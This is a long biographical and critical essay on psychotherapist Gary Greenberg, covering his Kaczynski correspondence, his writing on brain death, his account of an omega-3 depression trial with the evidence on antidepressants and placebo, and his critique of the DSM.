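# Gary Greenberg, psychotherapist and critic of psychiatric diagnosis

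## Training, clinical practice and first published work, 1979 to 2008

Gary Greenberg is an American psychotherapist and writer based in Connecticut. He is a contributing editor of *Harper's*, has written for *The New Yorker*, *The New York Times* and *Mother Jones*, and is best known for two books on psychiatry, *Manufacturing Depression* (2010) and *The Book of Woe* (2013). For some thirty years he has written about how doctors decide that a kind of suffering is an illness, and how the diagnosis changes the people who accept it. He is not the comedian or the Wichita State University psychologist of the same name.

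As a psychotherapist, Greenberg treats people by talking with them. He cannot prescribe drugs, unlike a psychiatrist, who is a medical doctor specializing in mental disorders. Both diagnose patients by listening to what they report, watching how they behave, and deciding which named disorder fits best. In the United States, the names and definitions come from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, which the American Psychiatric Association publishes and periodically revises. Most of its diagnoses rest on lists of symptoms, since no blood test or brain scan can confirm disorders such as depression. A diagnosis also has uses outside the clinic. In a 2016 interview with The Sun, a literary magazine, Greenberg named Peter Sedgwick as the critic of psychiatry he agrees with most. Sedgwick held that calling something an illness mainly gives a person access to resources,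 including compassion.

Greenberg earned an undergraduate degree from Swarthmore College in 1979, a master's from Southern Connecticut State University in 1983 and a doctorate from Saybrook University in 1992. He opened his first private practice, in New London, Connecticut, in 1983, according to his interview in The Sun, or in 1984, according to the biographical note published with it. He has also taught psychology at Connecticut College, according to his Salon author page. For some years he lived off the grid in a cabin in the woods, which later affected his career. A university press published his first book, *The Self on the Shelf* (1994), a study of recovery books.

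### His view of therapy

Greenberg says his goal as a therapist is for people to stop evading themselves and decide how to act on what they find. His explanation of how talking might help draws on Freud, who called psychoanalysis a "cure through love." Greenberg finds that love in the therapist's rapt attention and in caring enough to keep asking questions, more than in what the two discuss. He told The Sun that people come to therapy because events have disrupted the story they tell themselves about who they are. Patient and therapist create a new story, but he thinks the intimacy of the work does some of the healing, and that insights about parents or a boss matter less than patients tend to think.

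A therapist who gets this close to people acquires power over them. As a partial safeguard, Freud's followers learned to examine their countertransference, meaning their own feelings and prejudices toward a patient. Greenberg thinks psychiatry lost this check as it moved away from psychoanalysis. A psychiatrist who tells a patient that she has a chemical imbalance, and that a drug will treat it, admits no possibility of error. Greenberg would rather the doctor say that he does not know why she is suffering but that, in his experience, the drug may help. The proposal is modest and sensible, but it is less clear whether self-examination ever restrained analysts much. Psychoanalysts, who had all been taught to look for their own prejudices, were among the firmest defenders of the view that homosexuality is an illness.

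Greenberg thinks Freud looked too narrowly at the family for the causes of distress. A young man who cannot find a career may have an unresolved conflict with his father, but Greenberg would also discuss with him how, fifty years ago, he might have gone straight from high school into a well-paid factory job. If a woman who makes nuclear weapons comes in depressed, he thinks therapy should perhaps address the morality of her work.

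Greenberg is not opposed to drugs, or even to every use of diagnosis. He sends patients to a psychiatrist or physician when he thinks medication might help. When someone announces "I have ADHD," he asks what the label means to them and how it helps and limits them. In an interview with the therapist Deb Kory, he said that it is dishonest to begin therapy with a diagnosis one does not believe in. But he also told her that the language of brain disease becomes more justified as symptoms become more severe. He mentioned a patient in the hospital who was sure that laser beams were affecting her bones, and said he hoped that one of the drugs there would work. When asked, in effect, how a clinician knows when that language fits, he answered that nobody does. His own practice therefore rests on the same unaided judgment that he criticizes in psychiatrists.

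By 2016 Greenberg had stopped writing about his patients. He told *The Sun* that using their stories, however kindly, violates their trust. In his view, a disguise good enough to fool the patient turns the account into fiction, which means lying to the reader. He also doubts that even a careful writer can convey what happens in a therapy session. He almost always cringed when he read "Couch," a series of such pieces in *The New York Times*.

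### The Kaczynski letters

In *Don't try this at home*, a note on his website, Greenberg calls "In the Kingdom of the Unabomber" (1999) his first published article. It was his first for a general magazine, but he had already published academic articles and a book. The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, was the first person Greenberg wrote about and the one he wrote about at greatest length, but was never his patient.

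Its subject was Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley who had moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted sixteen bombs, which killed Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray and injured twenty-three other people. The press called him the Unabomber because his early targets were universities and airlines. In 1995 he pressed newspapers into printing his 35,000-word manifesto against industrial society. His brother David read it, began to suspect him and turned him in. Mello (2000) tells this history in *The Non-Trial of the Century*. He is a law professor who advised Kaczynski informally, and a mail bomb from another man had killed the judge he loved as a father.

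Kaczynski pleaded guilty in January 1998, and on January 24 Greenberg wrote to him to propose a biography. *Please forgive my intrusion into your life* (Greenberg, 1999) reproduces the opening of the letter and summarizes the rest. Greenberg presented himself as a psychologist with a research interest in the misuses of psychiatry, which he thought Kaczynski's diagnosis perfectly illustrated, and mentioned his own years in a cabin. He left out his other motive. A publisher had just rejected his proposal for a book about the drug war, and his agent had explained that he did not have a name. Greenberg recalls hanging up and saying to the phone, "How about Ted Kaczynski?" (*In the Kingdom of the Unabomber, Part II*).

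Kaczynski also had an agenda. He hoped to undo his plea, and a mental-health professional who disputed the diagnosis might help. Undoing it would have exposed him again to the death penalty, which he preferred to life in prison. In *Unabomber Dreams*, written for The Point after Kaczynski's death in 2023, Greenberg says he still does not know whether his own agenda or Kaczynski's was more unsavory.

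Kaczynski's first reply was four pages in pencil, courteous and without a correction. That spring he had asked through his lawyer for more information, and Greenberg had sent him a short autobiography and some academic writings, including two articles. Having read the articles, Kaczynski asked whether Greenberg really believed that there was no objective truth, and pointed out that a nuclear bomb has the same effects whatever culture it explodes in. In *In the Kingdom of the Unabomber, Part III*, Greenberg (1999) counts 27 letters between June 9, 1998, and June 1, 1999, twenty of them from a single four-month stretch. By 2023 his count was thirty; a few may have come later. He describes ruler-straight margins, exact grammar and a sense of humor "that stops just short of wiseass." He could not connect this correspondent with a man who had spent seventeen years perfecting bombs for strangers.

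### The dispute over schizophrenia

Before the trial, Kaczynski's lawyers told prosecutors that he had the paranoid form of schizophrenia, a severe disorder in which people typically lose touch with reality, for instance by hearing voices or holding fixed false beliefs. They contended that the illness had kept him from forming the criminal intent the law requires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski Has Schizophrenia, Defense Claims*. Kaczynski objected vehemently. He wanted to argue that the bombings were self-defense against technological society, according to Quimbee's case brief *United States v. Kaczynski*.

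The defense experts relied on Kaczynski's beliefs and way of life. Mello, drawing on William Finnegan's reporting from the trial, writes that they called him a high-functioning paranoid schizophrenic, a description that allows for the absence of obvious symptoms. The delusion they identified was his view that people are destroying themselves and the world through technology. Karen Bronk Froming, a defense psychologist, found a "predisposition to schizophrenia" and said his anti-technology views cemented her conclusion, according to Bruce Levine, who rejects the diagnosis. Another defense expert read the diaries and found despair at his inability to form normal relationships, which she thought contradicted his claim that he had chosen solitude. Mello dismisses this as "circular psychobabble," though he concedes in a footnote that he had not seen all of the journals.

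Sally Johnson, a psychiatrist with the federal Bureau of Prisons, reached a similar view after the court appointed her to evaluate Kaczynski, who had asked to represent himself. Franklin recounts that she found him competent to stand trial, and Levine notes that she also made a provisional diagnosis. *Competency to Stand Trial and Defendants Who Lack Insight*, an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, gives the diagnosis from her examination as paranoid schizophrenia. The findings are compatible because a defendant can be ill and still understand the proceedings. The judge ruled that Kaczynski had asked to represent himself too late, and Kaczynski took the plea.

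Greenberg's case against the diagnosis begins with the DSM's own rules, as he set them out for The Sun. A patient must have two of five symptoms:

- delusions
- hallucinations
- disorganized speech
- grossly disorganized or catatonic behavior
- "affective flattening," a lack of emotion

The symptoms must last at least six months, with no other disorder or substance abuse present. Greenberg says Kaczynski did not meet these criteria and that the psychiatric report was fairly open about this. He grants that psychiatrists may use clinical judgment to diagnose someone who does not meet the criteria.

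Much then depends on whether Kaczynski had a delusion at all. The experts saw significance in his rage at airplanes passing over his cabin. A classic paranoid delusion would be that the CIA had sent the plane to spy on him. Greenberg says Kaczynski took the plane personally because it brought technology into a life he had arranged to keep free of it. Kaczynski made the same distinction in his letters, complaining that the experts made it appear that he thought the harms of progress "were directed at me personally" and that he saw a deliberate plan to destroy freedom. If he believed only that technology erodes freedom, many sane authors agree with him.

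Greenberg's broader criticism is that the lawyers and psychiatrists put the manifesto's philosophical questions, such as whether technology is inherently evil, in a medical framework and so "took away any need to consider the answers." He had made the general point more sharply in *Gary Greenberg and the Unabomber* (1999), a discussion on the WELL, an early online community. When a participant suggested that a nun's superiors could judge whether her visions were normal for a nun, Greenberg replied that superiors are the people most likely to feel threatened by dissent, and that no such authority exists for most patients. He argued that the clinician has to decide whether an idea is a delusion or merely subversive, and that no science can settle the question.

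If no science can separate a delusion from a subversive idea, then Greenberg also cannot be "sure," as he told The Sun he was, that Kaczynski "is not schizophrenic and never has been." Kaczynski had pointed to this weakness with his question about objective truth. Greenberg's narrower claim, that the experts failed to follow their own manual, is easier to defend.

Greenberg's explanation of motive is also incomplete. He says the lawyers wanted the diagnosis because it made an execution less likely. That is convincing about the lawyers, but it does not explain the diagnosis by Johnson, whom the court appointed. (Greenberg describes the psychiatrists as working for the defense in the 2016 interview and for the government in the 2023 essay.) It also does not explain an opinion given years before the arrest, when David Kaczynski and his wife, Linda Patrik, took some of Ted's letters to a psychiatrist.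 According to an account on PsychiatryOnline, the psychiatrist said Ted probably had schizophrenia. Like Greenberg, that psychiatrist was judging Ted from his letters. But the family had letters that David found bizarre, while Greenberg had letters Ted wrote as a prisoner who needed him to vouch for his sanity. I would not put much weight on either reading.

The complaint about the trial itself is better supported. Finnegan, who covered it, writes in Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* that he was surprised to conclude that Kaczynski had been deprived of his day in court. In *United States v. Theodore John*, published by Midpage, a dissenting appeals judge wrote that Kaczynski's "excellent lawyers misled him" about their strategy. Both conclusions are compatible with the view that he was ill.

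Greenberg did not want to excuse Kaczynski. In a later discussion on the WELL, Edelstein and Silberman's *Gary Greenberg, The Noble Lie* (2008), he pleaded "guilty as charged" to identifying with Kaczynski, whose disgust at the modern world he partly shared. Greenberg thought the diagnosis spared other people the discomfort of identifying with Kaczynski and covered up the fact that he was evil.

### From the letters to a career

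Kaczynski at one point agreed to give Greenberg his first interview, and a national magazine offered a $10,000 contract. The editor wanted a long question-and-answer piece with as little of Greenberg in it as possible. An agent told Greenberg to break the contract and sell a book instead. In *Pimping For Kaczynski*, Greenberg admits that the idea made him weak in the knees, but it also worried him because he had assured Kaczynski that he would not exploit him. He decided that he could not be the kind of writer the agent wanted, and he had no time to reconsider. Kaczynski eventually said no, and neither the biography nor the interview came about.

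Greenberg turned his correspondence with Ted Kaczynski into a 23,000-word memoir for *McSweeney's*, a small literary magazine. Salon's *Unabomber finds literary success behind bars* quoted the magazine's editor, Dave Eggers, as saying that the piece "cooks." Greenberg could not quote Kaczynski's letters for copyright reasons, so readers had to take his word that they were calm and rational, a serious handicap for an article that disputed a diagnosis. Eggers became famous just as the issue appeared and kept mentioning the article in interviews. Soon Greenberg was writing for *The New Yorker*. "So I owe it all to Ted Kaczynski," he wrote on the WELL. Errol Morris later made a half-hour documentary from the story.

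### "As Good as Dead"

*The New Yorker* published Greenberg's "As Good as Dead" in August 2001. The article is about brain death, the doctrine that a person whose whole brain has irreversibly stopped working is dead, even if a respirator keeps the lungs moving and the heart is still beating. The doctrine matters because, under what Scientific American calls the dead-donor rule, surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead.

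Greenberg laid out his argument on the WELL, in the thread that Edelstein and Silberman opened. By 1968, he wrote, doctors knew that certain comas were irreversible, and they could have withdrawn life support from those patients for that reason alone. But the patients would then have died only when their heart and breathing stopped, and by then their organs would have been ruined. A Harvard committee instead changed the definition of death to include the loss of the brain, which let surgeons leave the respirator running until they removed the organs. Greenberg considers this a legal and philosophical decision with a weak biological rationale. A summary by IRE, an organization of investigative journalists, quotes him calling the concept a "way of dodging ethical questions." By his figure, transplants were then saving over 15,000 people a year.

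A presidential commission considered the biological rationale for brain death in 1980, according to a synopsis in the University of Rochester's *As Good As Dead*, a discussion guide for Christian readers. The commission declined to define death as the permanent loss of consciousness, because that would raise questions about advanced dementia. It held that without a working brain the organs no longer form an integrated whole. According to First Things' *Brain Death*, the neurologist D. Alan Shewmon disputes this, arguing that tissues and organs can form an integrated whole by interacting, without any one organ controlling the rest. Few of his colleagues accept his conclusion that many transplant operations kill the donor.

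In a later passage that appears in First Things' *Doubts about Brain Death*, Greenberg writes of patients who began to breathe on their own after doctors had declared them dead. These look like mistaken diagnoses, which are alarming but don't challenge the definition of brain death. He also describes a small boy whose brain had been destroyed by an infection and whose mother cared for him at home for twenty years. That case is evidence against the claim that a body falls apart without its brain. The goose bumps and twitching limbs he cites in the 2001 article are weaker evidence. The guide's author objects that such reflexes don't require an integrated whole and calls his treatment of them "slightly misleading."

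The article also describes Nicholas Breach, a fourteen-year-old with a brain tumor who wanted to donate his organs but was unlikely to become brain-dead. Under the protocol for such patients, doctors withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop and declare death soon afterward, which makes a successful transplant less likely. Robert Truog, who criticizes the protocol, would let patients or families openly choose to end life by donation.

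Readers objected to Greenberg calling brain death an invention and said that doing so in public would discourage organ donors. He answered that they wanted a useful deception to go unchallenged. His answer is unfair to anyone who thinks the definition is correct. The committee's interest in organs explains why it asked the question in 1968 but does not show that its answer was wrong.

### *The Noble Lie*

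The brain-death essay and the Kaczynski story both went into *The Noble Lie* (2008), along with chapters on addiction, homosexuality and depression. The depression chapter grew out of a clinical trial he had joined. The title comes from Plato, who allowed rulers to tell a falsehood that serves the common good. Greenberg argues that people invent diseases rather than discover them. In his view, calling heavy drinking a disease is a moral decision that drinkers deserve treatment. That decision may well be right, but doctors present it as a scientific finding. His publisher came up with the subtitle, *When Scientists Give the Right Answers for the Wrong Reasons*, and Greenberg did not much like it.

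Greenberg argued on the WELL that the reasons can do harm even if the answers are right, because a diagnosis can become a fixed identity. Under the addiction model, an addict remains one for life, and someone who attributes misery to faulty biochemistry is "that much less likely" to look for its causes in society or to act on them. This is plausible, but he offered it there as an observation, without studies comparing how patients with and without a diagnosis behave.

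Critics disagreed about *The Noble Lie* (2008). Publishers Weekly called Greenberg's questions urgent but his handling of them muddled, and judged that others had explored them "more capably and cogently." The *New Scientist* reviewer, whom Greenberg quotes on his website, admired him for doing more than pointing out paradoxes, adding that these are hard problems and people may reasonably welcome a half-decent solution. The chapter on depression brought Greenberg the most hateful mail of his life.

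## The depression trial and Manufacturing Depression, 2007 to 2010

Greenberg had been thinking about depression since around 1990, when clients began arriving with the diagnosis and a prescription for Prozac, an antidepressant that had been on the market for about two years. He told The Sun that at first he wondered whether he had been missing the illness in his own patients. The drug bothered him less than the diagnosis patients needed to get it.

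In 2006 Greenberg volunteered as a subject in a clinical trial, suspecting that antidepressant trials were "at best troubled and at worst rigged." His account, "Manufacturing Depression," ran in *Harper's* in May 2007. It led to a book of the same name in 2010, according to a later note on the magazine's website, *Gary Greenberg's "Manufacturing Depression" (2007)*.

### The trial

Greenberg (2007) says in *Manufacturing Depression* that he went to Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston to join a study of minor depression, a provisional diagnosis that required only two of the DSM's nine symptoms of depression. He thought anyone who followed the news would have two. The study offered the antidepressant Celexa and the herb St. John's wort. He told the psychiatrist, George Papakostas, that he was a therapist, distrusted the drug industry and would write about whatever happened.

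Papakostas gave Greenberg a structured interview, in which the clinician reads out questions that closely restate the DSM's criteria. He then told Greenberg that he had major depression, mild but chronic, rather than minor depression, and could join at least four other studies. Greenberg found this hard to believe. He had smiled and joked through the interview, and of the about seven hundred patients he had treated, he thought only ten or twenty had major depression as he understood it, which left them unable to get out of bed or think of much besides dying.

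Greenberg signed up for a study of omega-3 fatty acids, the active ingredient of fish oil. When he came back a week later, the staff had moved him to a different study because the first was full, which they explained only after he questioned the new consent form. Everyone in the new study took pills from two bottles. One group received the omega-3 EPA and a placebo, another received the omega-3 DHA and a placebo, and the third received two placebos. Neither the subjects nor the psychiatrists knew who was in which group.

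Before handing over the pills, Papakostas asked when Greenberg had last felt good, or "symptom-free," for at least thirty days. Greenberg laughed, because he counted himself lucky to feel good for the length of a sentence. But he kept thinking about the thirty days. He had planned to start the pills the next morning but took them that day in a restaurant, tempted by the idea that these doctors might cure him of himself.

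At visits every two weeks, Greenberg filled out questionnaires and answered questions from the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, the standard measure in antidepressant trials. The British psychiatrist Max Hamilton devised it in the late 1950s by listing what his depressed patients had in common. The scale has seventeen items and a maximum score of fifty-two. Greenberg points out that ten of the items concern things like sleep and appetite, which antidepressants are most likely to change. Four naps in a week added two points to his score. When he asked what "excessively" self-critical meant, a second psychiatrist, Christina Dording, said the comparison was with how he was when not depressed, which assumed that he was depressed now. The last item gives up to two points to a patient who denies being ill, so disagreeing with the diagnosis can raise the score. Dording skipped it, saying people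 who came there typically scored zero.

Both psychiatrists told Greenberg he was getting better. At the last visit Dording called him "much improved" and offered a follow-up appointment, but would not say what he had been taking. He sent some of his pills to a laboratory, which found no fish oil in them.

Greenberg has given different accounts of how he felt. In 2007 he wrote that the improvement in his scores was "news to me." In that account, the scale registered a recovery he could not detect. In 2016 he told The Sun that he had started to feel better during the trial, seemingly from a placebo effect, and had begun to wonder whether he really had an illness. He also said he was due a year's supply of omega-3 for taking part, which the 2007 article does not mention. In 2010 he had told Amy Goodman of Democracy Now! only that the hospital offered him a further trial in which he would knowingly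 take fish oil. On his website, Greenberg describes an older article of his featuring a woman who improved on placebo and received a year's worth of the antidepressant Effexor as a reward. He may have merged her story with his own. I would trust the 2007 version, which he wrote within months of the visits.

### What his case can show

The researchers published their results long after Greenberg's article. *A Double-Blind, Randomized Controlled Clinical Trial Comparing Eicosapentaenoic Acid Versus Docosahexaenoic Acid* (Mischoulon, Nierenberg and colleagues, 2015) almost certainly describes his trial. The grant number, lead investigator and two-bottle design match, although the paper gives the dose as one gram a day and Greenberg wrote two. The researchers counted a patient as a responder if the Hamilton score fell by at least half. The response rate was 47.5 percent on placebo (28 of 59 people),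 43.3 percent on EPA and 44.8 percent on DHA. The researchers had expected 30 percent on placebo and 50 percent on omega-3, and they stopped recruiting early because an interim check found no difference between the groups.

Improvement among people taking placebo was therefore common in this trial. This doesn't show whether antidepressants work, because nobody in the trial was taking one. It also doesn't show that Greenberg was never depressed. People tend to enter trials when they feel worse than usual, and many would improve without any pill. The trial had no untreated group, so the 47.5 percent figure combines the placebo effect with ordinary recovery.

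Greenberg's case is better evidence about the procedure. A psychiatrist diagnosed him with a disorder he did not recognize in himself, and two psychiatrists then reported a recovery that, by his 2007 account, he had not noticed. They had no independent test that could have shown they were wrong.

Greenberg has sometimes drawn broader conclusions from his experience in the trial than it supports. In Simon and Greenberg (2010), *Gary Greenberg, Manufacturing Depression*, an online discussion, Jennifer Simon suggested that psychiatry could address both relationships and the brain, since the two are not really separable. Greenberg supposed that it could, but said this was "not modern psychiatry," and cited his interview at the hospital as an example. A trial is a poor example because researchers have to ask everyone the same questions in order to compare the answers, and a psychiatrist treating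 a patient does not.

Psychiatrists who debated Greenberg on the radio usually began by accusing him of faking his symptoms to get into the trial. He told The Sun that he had not lied, but that the researchers could not have known if he had, whereas nobody can fake diabetes. His denial is credible, since he had told Papakostas who he was and what he planned to do. The comparison with diabetes proves less than he thinks, because people can also fake migraines, which are real. But it does show how much the diagnosis of depression depends on what patients report, and Greenberg had arrived insisting that he would qualify.

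### The book's argument

*Manufacturing Depression* opens with a young marine biologist, interested in mussels, who happens to discover serotonin, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *A Frustrating Mess* (2010). (The biologist, Betty Twarog, actually discovered that serotonin is present in the brain, where it carries signals between nerve cells.) Greenberg then warns readers that his story is not one of happy accidents that improve everyone's life.

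His central argument is that happiness has become a duty. He told The Sun that Western societies have taught people to pursue happiness since the Enlightenment, so someone who is unhappy seems to have failed. Taking a drug to become happy also seems like a failure of self-reliance. Illness excuses both apparent failures. A company can therefore sell Prozac more easily as a cure for a chemical imbalance than as a pill that makes people more confident and less sensitive to rejection, though Greenberg thinks the latter is roughly what it does.

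Greenberg traces this idea back about 150 years, to the first drugs that attacked specific diseases. Antidepressants were discovered by accident in 1952, when tuberculosis patients at a New York hospital became euphoric on a drug called Marsilid, and doctors began to prescribe it for melancholy. Scientists found that the drug kept the brain from breaking down serotonin, and some concluded that depressed people must have too little. In the early 1960s the drug company Merck bought 50,000 copies of a book by a doctor who promoted this theory, and distributed them to other doctors. Greenberg told Goodman that patients who felt better on a drug then took this as proof that they had been ill, reasoning by which a headache relieved by aspirin would prove an aspirin deficiency.

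When Kory suggested that companies had looked for an illness to fit their drugs, Greenberg answered that it was "not quite that conspiratorial." He thinks the industry was mostly clever and lucky until the mid-1990s, and that after that it knowingly advertised a theory that scientists had given up.

The book also takes up the political complaint of *The Noble Lie*, that blaming biochemistry draws attention away from society. Its last chapter, "The Magnificence of Normal," describes patients who organize around their illness. Greenberg had hoped that many people who thought of themselves as sick might start to question the society that made them miserable, but the patients he met wanted better drugs and a normal life. He is careful not to criticize anyone struggling to get through the day. His disappointment is still a little unfair, because a person too depressed to get out of bed is not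 going to change society either, and a drug that helps might be the first step.

Greenberg also found problems in the argument that psychiatric drugs make people sicker, in a June 2010 piece listed by The American Scholar. He told Kory that he often has to reassure patients that he does not disapprove of their antidepressants. But he does expect people who take them for years to struggle with the question of what comes from the drug and what comes from themselves.

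Greenberg's website lists Stephanie Merritt's review in The Observer, which called the book vital reading, and one in The Guardian by the biologist Lewis Wolpert, who disagreed with it. The Nation's *Job's Comforters* credited Greenberg with wanting to restore the sense that mental illness is a way of making meaning. That is hard to accept of severe depression, and it goes further than Greenberg usually does. He told Kory he was sure that some people who qualify for the diagnosis have a biological fault that would make them depressed in almost any circumstances. He objects that nobody can identify these people, so doctors treat everyone with the diagnosis as if they had the fault.

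### Counting the ways to be depressed

A patient qualifies for a diagnosis of major depression with five of nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowing, fatigue, guilt or worthlessness, poor concentration, and thoughts of death. Because the list has only nine symptoms, two patients with five each must share at least one.

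Two patients diagnosed with depression may share only one symptom. One might have low mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue, while the other has fatigue, loss of pleasure, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death. Both also meet the DSM's requirement of either depressed mood or loss of interest, though they share only fatigue. Even a shared symptom can take opposite forms, because "disturbed sleep" covers both people who cannot sleep and people who sleep all day.

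There are 126 ways to choose exactly five symptoms from nine. Patients may also have six, seven, eight or all nine, which adds 84, 36, 9 and 1, for a total of 256. The rule about core symptoms excludes the 29 combinations drawn entirely from the other seven, 21 of which have exactly five symptoms.

| | Exactly five symptoms | Five or more symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Any symptoms | 126 | 256 |
| At least one core symptom | 105 | 227 |

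Greenberg told Kory that there were 125 symptom combinations, one short of the number with exactly five symptoms if the core rule is ignored. In *The Book of Woe*, he gives "more than seventy," which is true but much too low. That figure may come from the five-symptom combinations that include depressed mood, of which there are exactly seventy. The correct total is 227, which would have served him better than either figure.

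He told The Sun that the checklist is plainly "bad science." That judgment is hasty, because lupus also looks very different from one patient to the next, and doctors classify it partly by counting features from a list. The variety in depression would matter less if researchers had found a common cause behind it, but they have not. It also appears in real patients. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression Is Not a Consistent Syndrome*, used a somewhat finer list of symptoms and found 1,030 different profiles among 3,703 depressed outpatients. The most common profile described fewer than 2 percent of the patients.

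### Placebo and serotonin

Greenberg wrote in 2007 that the six leading antidepressants had failed to outperform placebo in more than half of the trials used to approve them. In 2016 he told The Sun that in more than half of the trials "the placebo did better than the drug." The later claim is wrong because a trial can fail even when the drug does better than placebo, if the difference is too small to rule out chance. A high placebo response makes failure more likely, and Mischoulon and colleagues note that trials rarely succeed when it exceeds 40 percent.

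The earlier statement is close to what Turner and colleagues (2008) found in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They compared journal articles with the records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. Of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, the agency judged only 38 positive. Nearly all of those were published, while 22 of the other 36 were not, and 11 more were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded. These findings strongly support Greenberg's suspicion of the system. He had also complained that a company needs only two successful trials for approval and may run as many as it likes.

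But when Turner and colleagues combined all the trials, including the unpublished ones, each drug still beat placebo. The average advantage was about 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Cipriani and colleagues (2018) found much the same figure in a review of 522 trials of 21 antidepressants, and every drug did better than placebo. Greenberg did not claim otherwise in his article, where he wrote that "drugs do work."

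Stone and colleagues (2022) examined how much antidepressants help by analyzing the individual records of more than 73,000 patients in 232 trials submitted to the FDA. Hamilton depression scores fell by an average of 9.8 points on a drug and 8.0 on placebo, so the improvement on placebo was 82 percent of the improvement on a drug. Greenberg had written, citing the psychologist Irving Kirsch, that nearly 80 percent of the drug effect was really a placebo effect. His figure is close to the later result, but some of the improvement on placebo is recovery that would have happened anyway, so it cannot all be called a placebo effect.

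Greenberg also remarked that a patient could gain two points just by eating and sleeping better. That is true of one patient, but a small average benefit can conceal a large one for a few. Stone and colleagues estimated that about 15 percent of participants improved substantially because of the drug, beyond the placebo effect, but could not predict which ones would. Their result fits better with what Greenberg told Kory about an unidentified minority than with his remark about eating and sleeping.

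Expectation also affects people who stop taking the drugs. Henssler and colleagues (2024) pooled 79 studies and found that 31 percent of patients reported symptoms after stopping an antidepressant, compared with 17 percent after stopping a placebo.

Greenberg was right about serotonin before many doctors would say so publicly. He wrote in 2007 that nobody had proved that depressed people have too little of it, or established how much a brain should have. *The Serotonin Theory of Depression* (Moncrieff et al., 2022) reviewed the main lines of research and found no consistent evidence for a deficiency, though other psychiatrists disputed its methods. Erritzoe and colleagues (2023) then reported, from brain scans, that 17 depressed patients released less serotonin than 20 healthy people did when given a stimulant, but the study was small and needs repeating. For now, "unproven" is a safer description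 of the deficiency theory than "discredited," the word Greenberg used in The Sun. Whether antidepressants help is a separate question, since a treatment can work for reasons nobody understands.

### "The War on Unhappiness"

Greenberg was reviewing books for *Harper's* by March 2004, according to the byline of his review *Misery's Fogs*. It is less clear when he became a contributing editor. WNYC's *Positive Psychology* (2010) called him a contributor that August, and the magazine did not give him the title of contributing editor that September. The earliest dated source for the title is The Sun's biographical note of July 2016.

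In his September 2010 article, *The War on Unhappiness*, Greenberg (2010) turns from psychiatrists to his own profession. He reports from a conference of some six thousand psychotherapists in Anaheim, California, where speaker after speaker urged them to prove with data that their methods work. Insurers wanted such proof. That was difficult to provide because of a finding that all the schools of therapy work about equally well. Therapists call this the Dodo Bird Effect, after the character in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who declares that everyone has won. Greenberg adds that the only thing that makes a difference is whether patient and therapist believe in what they are doing.

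Advocates of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) claimed it was the exception. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck founded it in the early 1960s on the idea that misery comes largely from mistaken thoughts, which patients can learn to notice and correct. Therapists can follow a manual, so researchers can test CBT much as they would a drug. Greenberg repeats the critics' complaint that its advocates designed the tests and sometimes invented a weak rival therapy for it to beat. He objects more deeply to its outlook, and told Kory that CBT is "an ideology of optimism" meant to erase the tragic side of life.

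Later evidence has given both sides some support. Cuijpers and colleagues (2023), reviewing 409 trials of CBT for depression, found that it worked considerably better than control conditions such as a waiting list or usual care. Its advantage over other therapies was tiny and mostly disappeared in further checks, which is consistent with the dodo bird verdict that different therapies work about equally well. Trials cannot settle whether optimism is a shallow view of life, but a depressed patient may reasonably prefer such a view if it helps.

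Greenberg's main target at the conference was Martin Seligman, the founder of positive psychology, which studies what makes people flourish. Seligman had become known for experiments in which dogs given electric shocks they could not escape later stopped trying to escape, even when they could. He told the audience that the Army had agreed to teach and measure resilience throughout its ranks, in effect an experiment on 1.1 million soldiers. He hoped more of them would come out of combat stronger, and said General George Casey, the Army chief of staff, saw the program as a model for civilians too. The therapists gave him a standing ovation.

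Greenberg was appalled. The soldiers had not really volunteered, and he feared that the training would leave them untroubled by the terror they saw and caused. That is a serious worry when an army at war runs the program, but he had no results to judge it by, and reducing soldiers' nightmares does not necessarily weaken their conscience. Greenberg also mentions a talk on helplessness that Seligman gave to the CIA in 2002. Two psychologists in the audience later helped the agency develop its harsh interrogations. Seligman says he believed he was helping Americans resist torture.

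Greenberg contrasts this certainty with a session he had with a patient just before the trip. She was afraid to leave her husband, a drug addict. As they talked, she connected the fear with her father, also an addict, who had died in a snowbank after her mother threw him out. She asked how Greenberg had got them to that point, and he said he had not known where they would end up. He later regretted the answer, because he thought she had been asking why he believed the conversation was worth having, and he had expressed only doubt.

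## The DSM-5 dispute and The Book of Woe, 2010 to 2019

Greenberg told Kory that he was "happily ignoring the whole thing" when *Wired* magazine called to ask whether the DSM was worth an article. The American Psychiatric Association was preparing a fifth edition, and the psychiatrists Robert Spitzer and Allen Frances, lead editors of DSM-III (1980) and DSM-IV (1994), were unhappy with it. Greenberg's article, *Inside the Battle to Define Mental Illness*, came out at the end of 2010. He thought it raised old questions, but readers reacted so strongly that he wrote *The Book of Woe: The DSM and the Unmaking of Psychiatry*, which appeared in May 2013, the same month as DSM-5.

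The article begins before dawn at Frances's house in California, where he says that mental disorder has no definition and that the idea of one is "bullshit." He came to regret the word. Lawyers quoted it to discredit him as an expert witness, opponents of psychiatry claimed him as an ally, and he worried that it would encourage patients to stop their medication. In *The Book of Woe*, Greenberg concedes that Frances meant only that no clear line separates illness from ordinary trouble, and that a good clinician with a decent manual can manage without one. Frances compared the manual to a medieval map with dragons in the unexplored parts, and told Greenberg that "you wouldn't want to be without that map."

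### Why Frances opposed the new edition

Spitzer complained first. Darrel Regier, the association's research director, had refused to show him the minutes of the DSM-5 meetings, and everyone working on the revision had to sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2008 Spitzer asked Frances to join him in a letter of protest. Frances agreed with every word but was retired and wanted to stay out of it.

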